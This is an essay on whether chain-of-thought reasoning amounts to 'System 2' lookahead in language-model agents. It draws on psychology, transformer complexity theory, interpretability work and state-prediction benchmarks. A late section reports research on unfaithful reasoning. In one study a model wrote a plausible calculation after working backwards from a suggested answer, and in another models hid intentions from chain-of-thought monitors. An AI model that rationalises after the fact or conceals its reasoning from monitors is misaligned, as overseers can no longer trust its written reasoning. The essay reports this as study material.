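The classic way to distinguish tree search from reliance on stored values is to devalue the reward. Rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then remove the lever and make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. When the lever returns, rats with moderate training press less because they can work out that pressing leads to food they no longer want. Rats with very long training keep pressing because the stored value of the lever has not changed. Daw and his colleagues explained this shift by proposing that the brain relies on whichever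 method is currently more certain. Tree search is more certain early in training because it makes good use of limited experience, while stored values become trustworthy only after a lot of it.

The same test would work on the database agent. Suppose it has done the job a hundred times, always moving the old backup offsite, taking the snapshot, locking the database and converting it, ending at 95 GB. Today's documentation lists 35 GB for the conversion instead of 25, which would bring the total to 105 GB. An agent that computes the states would stop before locking the database, while one running on habit would lock it and get stuck. One changed decision would not prove that the agent had computed anything, since it may just be more cautious when numbers go up. But an agent relying on habit alone would find it hard to respond correctly to a series of such changes, some harmful and some harmless.

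The distinction between model-free and model-based learning only loosely matches dual-process theory. Model-free learning is one of many Type 1 processes, and much Type 2 thinking, such as solving logic puzzles, involves no actions or rewards. For questions about agents, though, this distinction is more useful than the one between fast and slow thinking because it concerns whether predicted states influence the choice.

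People's lookahead is quite limited. In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues had volunteers plan sequences of moves through a small network in which each move won or lost points. The volunteers tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss, even when later gains would have made it the best available. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. They could predict players' moves with a program that explores the most promising sequences first and drops those that look clearly worse. As players improved, the program fitted to their moves searched further ahead.

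Pruning is sensible because nobody can examine every possible plan, but it can eliminate the only workable one if that plan begins badly. For example, a planner that discards any plan with a slow first step will discard one that starts by moving 20 GB offsite overnight, even if no other plan works. An agent that looked ahead as well as people do would still miss downstream violations, so human System 2 is a poor benchmark for reliability.

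### Objections to the theory

Critics have attacked the long lists of paired features for decades. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the features don't reliably occur together, so there is no reason to speak of two systems. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer pointed out in 2011 that six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, while the theory seems to require that only two ever occur. Evans and Stanovich agree that the features don't always occur together, but reply that nobody has proposed a theory that requires them to. They argue that a single property found in all Type 2 processes and no Type 1 processes is enough to distinguish the two types, and the other features can vary.

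Melnikoff and Bargh renewed the objection in 2018, arguing that psychologists had never shown that properties such as being conscious, intentional and controllable fall into two clusters. Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, responded in the same journal that year with *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. The reply based on defining features also answers this version of the objection.

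The version of dual-process theory that survives, however, is much narrower than the one in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which covers everything from face reading to statistics. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their model now looks very similar to the single-process theory they oppose, in which people apply easy rules when they are short of time and demanding rules when they are not. Evans and Stanovich can point to brain imaging, in which different areas are active for belief-based and logic-based answers. They also point out that people who give the intuitive answer to a reasoning problem never cite the bias that produced it, but make up a logical justification instead. These are good reasons to think that people have little insight into their intuitions, but a single-process theory with many rules could probably accommodate them.

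De Neys (2022), writing from inside the field, raises a different challenge in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*. He criticises the assumption that intuition cannot produce certain answers. In the experiments he draws on, participants first answer under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, then answer again without a time limit. Many of those who end up with the logical answer gave it the first time. This suggests that sensitivity to logic does not distinguish Type 2 thinking from Type 1. *Emotion Beyond Bias* also concludes that the distinction explains less than it once did.

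De Neys also asks how people know when to start deliberating. If only deliberation can produce the right answer, a reasoner would have no sign that the intuitive answer is wrong until deliberation had already begun. He suggests that several intuitions arise at once with different strengths, and that people stop to think when none is clearly strongest. For agents, this implies that a model will decide to look ahead only if its fast output already contains some hint of a problem. If that output contains no trace of the disk problem, only a check that runs every time will help.

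Some researchers do not accept his revision. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, argues that experiments putting two processes in conflict support few conclusions about how either works alone. Dunn (2023) proposes dropping the distinction between intuition and deliberation and treating reasoning as a decision made by weighing several cues.

These objections have very little bearing on decoupling, the ability to suppose something and work out its consequences. The evidence for logical intuitions concerns which answers people can reach quickly. People plainly can decouple, and whether they do so through a separate type of process or a general one makes no difference to what an agent has to do. The objections are much more serious for arguments that infer one typical feature from another, as the usual argument about language models does.

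### The argument that a chain of thought is System 2

AI researchers were using dual-process vocabulary before chain-of-thought prompting existed. In a 2019 lecture, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio described moving from "System 1 deep learning" to "System 2 deep learning". He argued that neural networks had become good at perception and intuition and now needed to reason, plan and cope with unfamiliar situations. He presented this as a goal that networks had not yet reached. Since reasoning models arrived, surveys have tended to describe the goal as reached or nearly reached. One from 2025, by Zhong-Zhi Li and colleagues, is titled *From System 1 to System 2*.

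Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Human thinking comes in a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind.
2. A model that answers straight away resembles the fast kind.
3. A model that writes a chain of thought first resembles the slow kind.
4. Whatever resembles the slow kind in these respects can also do what slow thinking does for people, including thinking through consequences.

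These premises would imply that a chain of thought lets an agent look ahead. The conclusion depends on the last premise, which few authors state outright.

The claim about human thinking is defensible in the narrow form that Evans and Stanovich give it. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) support the comparison between immediate answers and fast thinking by noting that a network of fixed depth maps an input to an output in a fixed number of stages, however hard the problem is. In *Beyond Test-Time Memory*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that current language models mostly behave like System 1, since they predict the next token by retrieving patterns from the text so far and have no dedicated mechanism for planning. This fairly describes how a model produces a single token, but it applies equally to the tokens in a chain of thought,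 because the same network produces them in the same way.

A chain of thought gives a model a kind of working memory and lets it take more steps on harder problems. Samiei and colleagues illustrate this with multiplication. A model can recall 3 × 4 directly, but it has to work out 47 × 89 in several steps, combining smaller results.

They also raise a problem with counting this as System 2. A model may be reproducing short solution paths memorised from its training data. Its output would look like reasoning but fail as soon as a problem needed a longer path than any it had seen. They therefore propose testing models on problems whose shortest solutions are more complex than anything in the training set. Similarly, a person can recite a proof by heart without reasoning through it, and in psychology, rules that people have practised until they run automatically count as Type 1, however logical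 the rules are.

Researchers who use the analogy disagree about whether a chain of thought belongs to System 1 or System 2. In their 2023 paper on Tree of Thoughts (a method that has a model generate and compare several partial solutions), Shunyu Yao and colleagues likened a language model's token-by-token choices to System 1. Ordinary chains of thought were among the methods they wanted to improve on. They wanted a System 2 process that keeps several alternatives open, evaluates its position, and looks ahead or backtracks when necessary. Such a process is much closer to model-based control, which they also mention, than to writing at length.

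The weakest premise is that resemblance to Type 2 thinking implies the same abilities. Type 2 thinking is typically slow, serial and verbal, but critics of dual-process theory have shown that these typical features don't always occur together. Even the theory's defenders do not claim that slow thinking in people implies mental simulation. There is even less reason to infer it in a language model, which is built very differently from a person.

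### Three cases that separate slowness from lookahead

The database agent could spend two pages on the plan mentioned earlier, which gives a sensible reason for each step of "snapshot, lock, convert" but contains no disk figures. Its reasoning would be slow, verbal and step-by-step, and may well count as deliberation about the plan, but the agent would still not have predicted the state that any step would produce.

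Wang and colleagues have built something close to the opposite case, a network layer that plans before each token without writing anything down. The layer starts from a vector h₀ that encodes the text so far. It assumes that each later internal state depends linearly on the one before and on the next token representation u:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ

It then finds the sequence u₁ … u_T that minimises a total cost over T steps,

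½ Σ (hₜᵀQₜhₜ + uₜᵀRₜuₜ)

and passes on only the first element, u₁, to help choose the next token. The matrices A and B play the part of a world model, while Q and R determine which states and moves are costly. The network derives all of them from the context. Control engineers have used the same calculation since the 1950s and 1960s, and it has an exact solution that works backwards from the last step to the first. Adding such layers to existing language models raised scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by up to 27.8%.

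By the standard of simulation, this is lookahead: the layer computes states that have not occurred and lets them influence the present choice. By the standard of autonomy it looks like Type 1, since it runs at every token whether or not the problem calls for it. The two defining criteria that go together in people point in opposite directions here. It is also lookahead over internal vectors, and better mathematics scores do not tell us whether any of those vectors corresponds to a fact such as the space left on a disk. (Whether ordinary language models have learned to look ahead internally, without a special layer, is a separate empirical question.)

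In the third case, a fast model with reasoning switched off writes one line that calls a classical planner, which searches thousands of states in well under a second and returns a valid plan. Samiei and colleagues describe the same division of labour in arithmetic, where a language model can either multiply internally or write Python code and run it. The agent as a whole has looked ahead, and its decoupling is perfect because the planner's states are entries in a data structure, separate from the real disk. The language model itself has predicted nothing, although something still had to recognise that the task needed a planner.

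| Case | Slow, written reasoning | Predicts later states | What triggers the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of thought with no disk figures | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Layer that plans before each token | No | Yes, as internal vectors | The network's design, at every token |
| Fast model that calls a planner | No | Yes, in the planner | The model's decision to call it, or a rule in the scaffold |

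Judging by slowness leads to the wrong conclusion about lookahead in all three rows. It also obscures the last column, where Stanovich's distinction between capacity and detection reappears. The fast model, not the planning layer, has to detect when planning is needed, unless a developer has written a rule for this.

### An experiment on nudges and reasoning effort

An analogy that gets the mechanism wrong might still predict behaviour. Halimeh and colleagues tested this with agents that operate graphical interfaces, clicking through web pages as a person would. They used a model with reasoning switched off to represent System 1 and the same model at high reasoning effort to represent System 2, without claiming that the agents have two cognitive systems.

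A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or altering prices much. Some nudges work on automatic behaviour, such as when a website preselects a product. Others give people something to think about, such as what other customers prefer. Dual-process theory suggests that more deliberation should weaken the automatic kind and strengthen the reflective kind, and Halimeh and colleagues hypothesised both effects.

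The researchers ran 3,600 agents through a simulated online grocery store, adapting an earlier experiment with human shoppers. Each agent bought one of two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. The agents used six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the same three companies. A third of the agents saw a neutral page, a third found one product in each category already selected, and a third saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half of each group had reasoning switched off. The researchers also varied which product they promoted, so that an agent unaffected by the nudge would pick the promoted one half the time.

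| Condition | Chose the promoted product, no reasoning | Chose the promoted product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions came true. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the preselected product and multiplied the odds of choosing the highly rated one by 1.71. The second change was a rise of only two percentage points, from a level already near the ceiling.

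The averages also hide large differences between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, about chance level, down from 84%. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time, up from 91%, while the larger GPT-5.4 showed no such increase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the highly rated product every time in both settings, so reasoning could not raise its score. Halimeh and colleagues did not predict these patterns and treat them as tentative.

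Following the label may not be a weakness. The agents had to pick between two similar products with no stated preference from the user, and a customer satisfaction rating is some evidence of quality, so a careful shopper might use it too. Keeping the preselected milk is not obviously irrational either when the choice doesn't matter. The study clearly shows that a website's design can steer these agents, but it does not measure whether the steering made the user worse off.

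Dunn's suggestion about people offers a simpler explanation. If choosing means weighing cues, longer reasoning may just put more weight on informative cues, such as a rating, and less on uninformative ones, such as a ticked box. That would produce the same two shifts without separate systems. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

Halimeh and colleagues first checked that their reasoning setting was related to System 2. They had the models count letters in five words, 100 times per configuration, and accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. Counting letters is slow, serial work that benefits from keeping a running total, so this result supports the comparison with working memory. But counting letters does not involve supposing anything or predicting the result of an action. Neither does the shopping task, in which no purchase has later consequences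 that an agent could foresee. An agent could therefore respond to nudges exactly as predicted and still fail to foresee that its action would lock the database at 90 GB.

### Which parts of the analogy hold

The comparison with working memory works best as a description of what written steps do. A model that can write down intermediate results can carry out procedures that it otherwise gets wrong. But people ration deliberation because their working memory is very small, and Evans and Stanovich derive much of their theory from that limit. A language model can keep far more text in view, and its deliberation is limited mostly by the time and money that somebody is willing to spend.

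People and language models also differ in how they control deliberation. Halimeh and colleagues point out that people move between fast and slow thinking as the situation demands, whereas a model's training and settings largely determine how much it reasons. A reasoning model can still write more for one problem than for another within the same setting. But a user who selects high effort has decided only that the model should think about the problem, not that it should work out what a particular action leads to.

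Stanovich's separation of ability from disposition therefore applies to language models better than the division into fast and slow thinking. It does not depend on brains or on two systems, and it predicts a recognisable failure, in which an agent can project a state when asked but does not do so when it matters. A long chain of thought does not establish that an agent is looking ahead. Testing whether it projects consequences requires finding the states it predicts, changing the facts they depend on, as the experimenters did with the rats' food, and checking whether its choice changes too.

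## Why written steps help, and whether models look ahead without them

A language model can work out a future state in the text it writes or in the internal vectors it computes before each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, but it needs the previous layer's output first. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. Tracking a state through many changes can require more sequential operations than that.

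### Five objects in a row

Suppose somebody repeatedly reshuffles five objects that start in the order ABCDE. We can write each reshuffle as five digits, where the first digit is the place the first object moves to, the second is the place the second object moves to, and so on. For example, 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the rest alone. The first two reshuffles below come from *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025).

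| Reshuffle | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ABCDE |
| 42315 | DBCAE |
| 12534 | DBAEC |
| 21345 | BDAEC |
| 23451 | CBDAE |

Done this way, the task takes one operation per reshuffle, each using the row left by the one before. But two neighbouring reshuffles can be merged without knowing the row. For example, 42315 followed by 12534 has the same effect as 32514, and the last two reshuffles merge into 32451. Merging those two results gives 42135, which turns ABCDE into CBDAE in a single move. Somebody with enough helpers could merge all the pairs at the same time, then keep merging the results in pairs, and finish 1,000 reshuffles in 10 rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the number of reshuffles, but slowly.

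### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates, and ask how many stages a circuit needs as its input gets longer. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. The width of these circuits may grow at most polynomially with the input length, and a gate may take any number of inputs and compute whether most of them are 1. In the class NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the number of stages may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the rounds of merging do.

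Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains more, but nobody has proved it.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that each number inside the network uses a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is close to the 16 or 32 bits that real networks use. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

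The five objects come in through a theorem that David Barrington published in 1986. He showed that tracking five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed-depth transformer could do it for sequences of every length, then TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. (With three or four objects the task stays inside TC⁰, which is why everyone uses five.)

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* for two school exercises, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations, both simplified to use whole numbers modulo a prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. But a five-layer transformer can solve any of the arithmetic problems by writing out the solution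 line by line, and a four-layer transformer can do the same for the equations.

### What written steps add

Every token the model writes goes back in as input and passes through all the layers again. The model can compute the row after one reshuffle, write "DBCAE", and start the next reshuffle from there. Feng and colleagues describe this as effective depth growing in proportion to the length of the chain of thought.

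Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can reproduce any circuit with T gates, by computing one gate per step and writing down its value. Their proof stores the circuit's layout in the vectors that mark each token's position. It also allows a different network for every input length, whereas a real model uses one set of weights for all lengths.

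How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Possibly a little more, at most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
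| About n | Every task of tracking a state with finitely many values, including the five objects |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised attention mechanism and a slightly altered way of normalising the vectors. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn that small differences in setup like these can change what a transformer can express.

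Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, have since shown that extra steps never stop helping. For any reasonable budget of r(n) steps, where r(n) is at least n, and any ε above zero, some problem can be solved within r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not within r(n). Their proof rests on a 1965 theorem about computing time, so it does not need the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹.

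The row for about n steps implies that an agent can check a given plan with a chain that grows in proportion to the plan's length, provided the state has a fixed number of possible values. The agent does this by following the state through the plan's actions. Finding a plan is harder, because classical planning in general is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that this puts it outside P. If they are right, no chain of polynomial length can solve every planning problem.

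### What the theorems leave open

These theorems show what the network can do with some setting of its weights, but not that training finds those weights, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. Some theory does cover training, such as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), but such proofs concern much simpler settings than the training of a commercial model. Theorems about a correct chain of reasoning also don't guarantee that a real model writes one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *The Deterministic Horizon* that accuracy on exact state tracking falls with depth even when models write out their reasoning.

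The negative results apply only to inputs that are long enough. A network with several dozen layers has more than enough layers for the 10 rounds that 1,000 reshuffles need. So the theorems don't explain why a model fails on a short sequence.

In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B two reshuffles of five items and asked for the result. Without visible reasoning, the model got 3 of 100 right and typically copied the latest reshuffle as its answer. When it wrote intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right. Merging two reshuffles takes one lookup in a table with 120 rows and 120 columns, which is well within the reach of a fixed-depth network. The model had evidently learned to solve the problem in written steps but not to do the lookup without them.

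Lee's other measurements agree with the theory about how much writing the task takes. He gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists of people swapping rooms. The model wrote a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 tokens per swap. It got all five of the longest lists right and missed one of the ten shorter ones. However, five lists at each length is a small sample, and the study's only author works at a company.

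Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested whether written steps help only because worked solutions provide extra information during training. They trained small transformers from scratch and gave one group the intermediate rows as additional answers to learn, without feeding those rows back in as input. On the five-object task, only the transformers that received their own steps as input did well. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers.

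### How much of an agent's work is this serial?

Shuffled objects are a worst case, and many of the states that agents follow are easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes of state into four levels, which correspond to kinds of assignment in a computer program:

| Kind of change | In a program | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
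| Set once | let x = 4 | The size of the disk |
| Overwrite with a known value | x = 4, later x = 2 | The knife is in the drawer, then on the counter |
| Change relative to the old value | x = x + 5 | A counter that returns to zero after reaching its limit |
| Depends on another variable | swap x and y | Two files exchange names |

The agent examples are not from the paper, but they show that tracking facts in household tasks doesn't take a long chain of dependent operations. Each action in the planning formalism adds certain facts and deletes others, so to tell whether the robot is holding the knife, one only needs to search the text for the last successful action that affected that fact. The disk example is also easy, because 20 GB and 25 GB add up to the same total in either order.

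The serial difficulty arises when an action's effect depends on what earlier actions did, as when a script repeatedly moves whatever is in one folder into another. An agent that only puts things down and picks them up could in principle track its state without writing anything, so the shuffling theorems are a poor argument that it must write. Still, certain realistic versions of the transformer cannot express some tasks for inputs of every length, even when those tasks consist entirely of overwriting.

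### Looking for lookahead inside networks

Researchers mostly use two methods to find out what a network computes internally. The first is a probe, a small model trained to read some fact, such as the current row of objects, from the network's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. The second method, activation patching, tests whether the network uses particular vectors. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy those vectors from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes.

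Belinda Li and colleagues applied both methods to transformers that they had trained or fine-tuned on reshuffles. They found that the stretch of input a layer covers roughly doubles from one layer to the next, as expected if the network combines reshuffles in pairs, then combines those pairs. If the network simulated the shuffling step by step, each further layer would account for only one more reshuffle. Some networks learned a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then uses merging for the rest, and this variant was less reliable on long sequences. Which of the two a network learned was largely a matter of chance, though a preparatory training task could steer it.

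This shows that transformers can learn to track a state internally, though not in the way a person goes through a list. It isn't lookahead, however, because all the reshuffles were already in the input, each with its own position where the network could store partial results. An agent choosing its next action has not yet written its later actions.

Chess networks avoid this problem because the board gives them a place to represent moves that haven't been made. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the transformer inside Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Leela normally combines this network with a search through possible games, but the paper examines the network alone, as it chooses a move in a single pass. The network has a separate vector for each square of the board.

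The researchers took chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, changed each position slightly to spoil the solution, and patched Leela's activations one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. They also found attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between squares, that carry it from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the player's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

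That is good evidence that a network can represent future moves and let them affect the present one. It is unclear how general the result is, since the researchers chose positions where lookahead was likely to matter. They also did not show that Leela compares many lines the way a search program does. Chess also has fixed rules and a fully visible board, and Leela was trained only on chess.

The best-known evidence on whether language models look ahead comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for concepts, and found that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second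 line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green".

So the model had picked the last word first and written towards it, which is a modest form of planning under a constraint. But it was planning its own words, and a couplet doesn't react to what the model does the way a locked database does. The method also has limits, because the researchers traced the computation in an easier-to-read substitute for the model and report that this gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The changes they made to the real model's features are stronger evidence than the tracing.

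It is also unclear how common such planning is. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, noted that a model may prepare information specifically for later tokens, or the information it uses for the current token may also happen to help later. They trained models without any incentive to prepare. This considerably worsened performance on an artificial task but made little difference to small models on ordinary text, which suggests that small models mostly weren't preparing. The difference grew with model size.

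None of this work shows a language model internally projecting the state of an environment several actions ahead and checking that state against a rule. Models may do this, but the published demonstrations show shorter lookahead or different abilities.

### Networks that take more steps without writing

If the number of layers is the bottleneck, one remedy is to let the network take more steps internally. A recurrent network does this by carrying a memory that it updates at each token. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because their updates had to happen one after another. Many newer ones avoid this by making the updates simple enough to merge, but they can lose the ability to track state as a result. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) examines one popular family of these newer networks and finds that a version whose update rule depends on the input learns the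 reshuffling task with a single layer.

The benchmark with the four levels of state change directly compares transformers with recurrent networks, using models of 275 million parameters trained on sequences of up to 256 changes. Transformers did not fully learn the hardest level even at the lengths they trained on. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, learned it perfectly at those lengths, and one version continued to work at about ten times the length. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result: recurrent networks succeeded and transformers failed when the reshuffles were presented as program code with occasional printouts of the state.

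A model with a suitable design can still fail to learn the solution. The benchmark also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes the two designs and had ordinary training on general text. On the hardest level, it did no better than chance at any length. The network could have represented the solution, but general training did not produce it, much as with Qwen's two reshuffles.

Looped models reuse the same layers several times before producing a token. Since merging needs only about log n rounds, a few extra loops should in theory let a model handle much larger problems. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters and let users choose the number of loops. More loops improved its scores on reasoning tests, up to a point.

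A model can also continue a chain of thought without words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed a model's last internal vector back in as its next input instead of having it choose a token. Such a vector can represent several possible next steps at once. On a logic task that requires finding a path through a network of statements, the model reached 97% accuracy, against 77.5% with an ordinary chain of thought. On school mathematics it did worse, at 34% against 43%. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

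The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which drew a lot of attention in 2025, has two recurrent modules, a slow one meant for abstract planning and a fast one for details. With only 27 million parameters, it solved very hard Sudokus and, according to Guan Wang and colleagues, who built it, 40% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract pattern-finding. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, measured 32% on its hidden puzzles. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well as the two modules. Most of the gain came from an outer loop, hardly discussed in the original paper, in which the model repeatedly revised its whole answer.

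*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then reported 45% on the same test from a single network with 7 million parameters and no hierarchy. So repeated revision seems to help on puzzles, and the comparison with slow and fast thinking adds little to the explanation. Each of these small models was trained for particular kinds of puzzle, and none is an agent that acts in an environment.

Wang and colleagues built a planning layer that optimises over imagined later vectors before each token. This layer has to compute a path into the future, whereas a looped model only has room for more computation, and training determines how the model uses it. The planning layer also improved results on Sudoku. But a drawback of all designs that work without text is that if the database agent's projection exists only as vectors, nobody can read off 90, 90 and 115 GB and notice that the disk is too small.

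### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

A readable projection is worth much less if the agent chose its action some other way and wrote the figures afterwards. There is good evidence that models do this kind of thing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to do a calculation and suggested an answer. The calculation involved the cosine of a large number, which the model could not work out. Its text looked like a normal calculation, but internally the model had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would produce it.

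*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem on a larger scale by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints, asking whether one thing was larger than another, then asking again with the order reversed, to see if they argued for "yes" both times. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself this way on 13% of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on only 0.04%.

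Following a hint doesn't require a long computation, however, so the model can do it without writing anything about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that the important distinction is between reasoning that rationalises a decision and reasoning that the model needs in order to reach it. When they made a harmful task hard enough to require written steps, models revealed their intentions in the text. The models learned to hide those intentions only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

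Lee's experiment supports this view. The model got 3% right without writing and 96% with it, so it must have used the text to reach its answers. The rows it wrote were therefore part of the computation, even if they left out other things that influenced the model.

That argument is weaker for the database agent. A current model can add 25 GB to 90 GB in a single pass, so the agent could decide whether to lock the database and only then write down the figures. A developer can test for this by replacing 115 with 95 in the agent's notes just before it chooses. An agent that relies on its written projection should now go ahead with the lock. If it still refuses, the decision came from something else, perhaps a sum it did internally or a general reluctance to lock databases.

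## How accurately models predict states one step and many steps ahead

An agent that relies on its written projection needs the figures in it to be right. Researchers can test this by giving a model a starting state, the rules and a list of actions, then comparing the state it predicts with the one a program computes. The model doesn't have to choose actions or reach a goal, so these tests measure prediction separately from planning.

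### Predicting a whole grid

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on grids of about 250 cells in two, three or four dimensions. Each cell holds a number. The model receives the initial grid, the rules and a list of events as text, and has to return the complete final grid. In one small example, the first event moves an object one cell to the right, and the second puts an obstacle two cells above it. A third event would move the object up two cells, but the obstacle stops it after one. Other events recolour a connected region, mirror a block of cells, or make a region grow or shrink by one layer.

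The models ran without tools, at high reasoning effort where such a setting exists, and could use up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. A prediction counted as correct only if every cell was right, and a missing or unreadable grid counted as wrong.

With no events, every model copied the initial grid almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the six, got 95% of the grids right after one event, 45% after 16 and 13% after 64. Its accuracy also depended on the kind of event and the shape of the grid. Over lists of 8 to 64 events, it recovered 79 of 96 grids when the events recoloured regions, but only 17 of 96 when they added or removed layers. After 16 events, it got 49 of 64 two-dimensional grids right and 17 of 64 four-dimensional ones, although both had 256 cells.

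The wrong grids were often mostly correct. After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol had 82% of cells right on average, while returning the initial grid unchanged would have got 51% right. Claude 5 Sonnet returned a valid grid in only 58 of 192 cases at that length. Those 58 grids had about 90% of their cells right, so much of its low score comes from failing to return a valid grid.

### Predicting the result of one tool call

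Agents mostly act by calling tools. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what a single call will do, using 400 calls in 167 simulated environments, such as a fund management system and a login service. The model receives the full current state, the call and the code that the tool will run. It must predict the message that the tool returns and list every change to the state. Software then applies the listed changes to the old state, and the result must match the real next state exactly.

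With reasoning on, all seven models scored 99% to 100% on calls that change nothing. That is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always predicted "no change" would score 100%. On calls that do change the state, they scored between 19% and 25%:

| Model | State-changing calls, reasoning off | State-changing calls, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 19.7% |
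| GLM-5 | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.0% | 24.7% |

Only DeepSeek gained much from reasoning. The number of things a call changed affected accuracy far more. With reasoning off, the models correctly predicted 36% to 72% of calls that changed one thing and 0% to 4% of calls that changed five. Accuracy recovered somewhat at seven changes, because many of those calls repeat one simple change, such as marking each day in a range as blocked. The models seem to fail when they have to work out several different changes at once.

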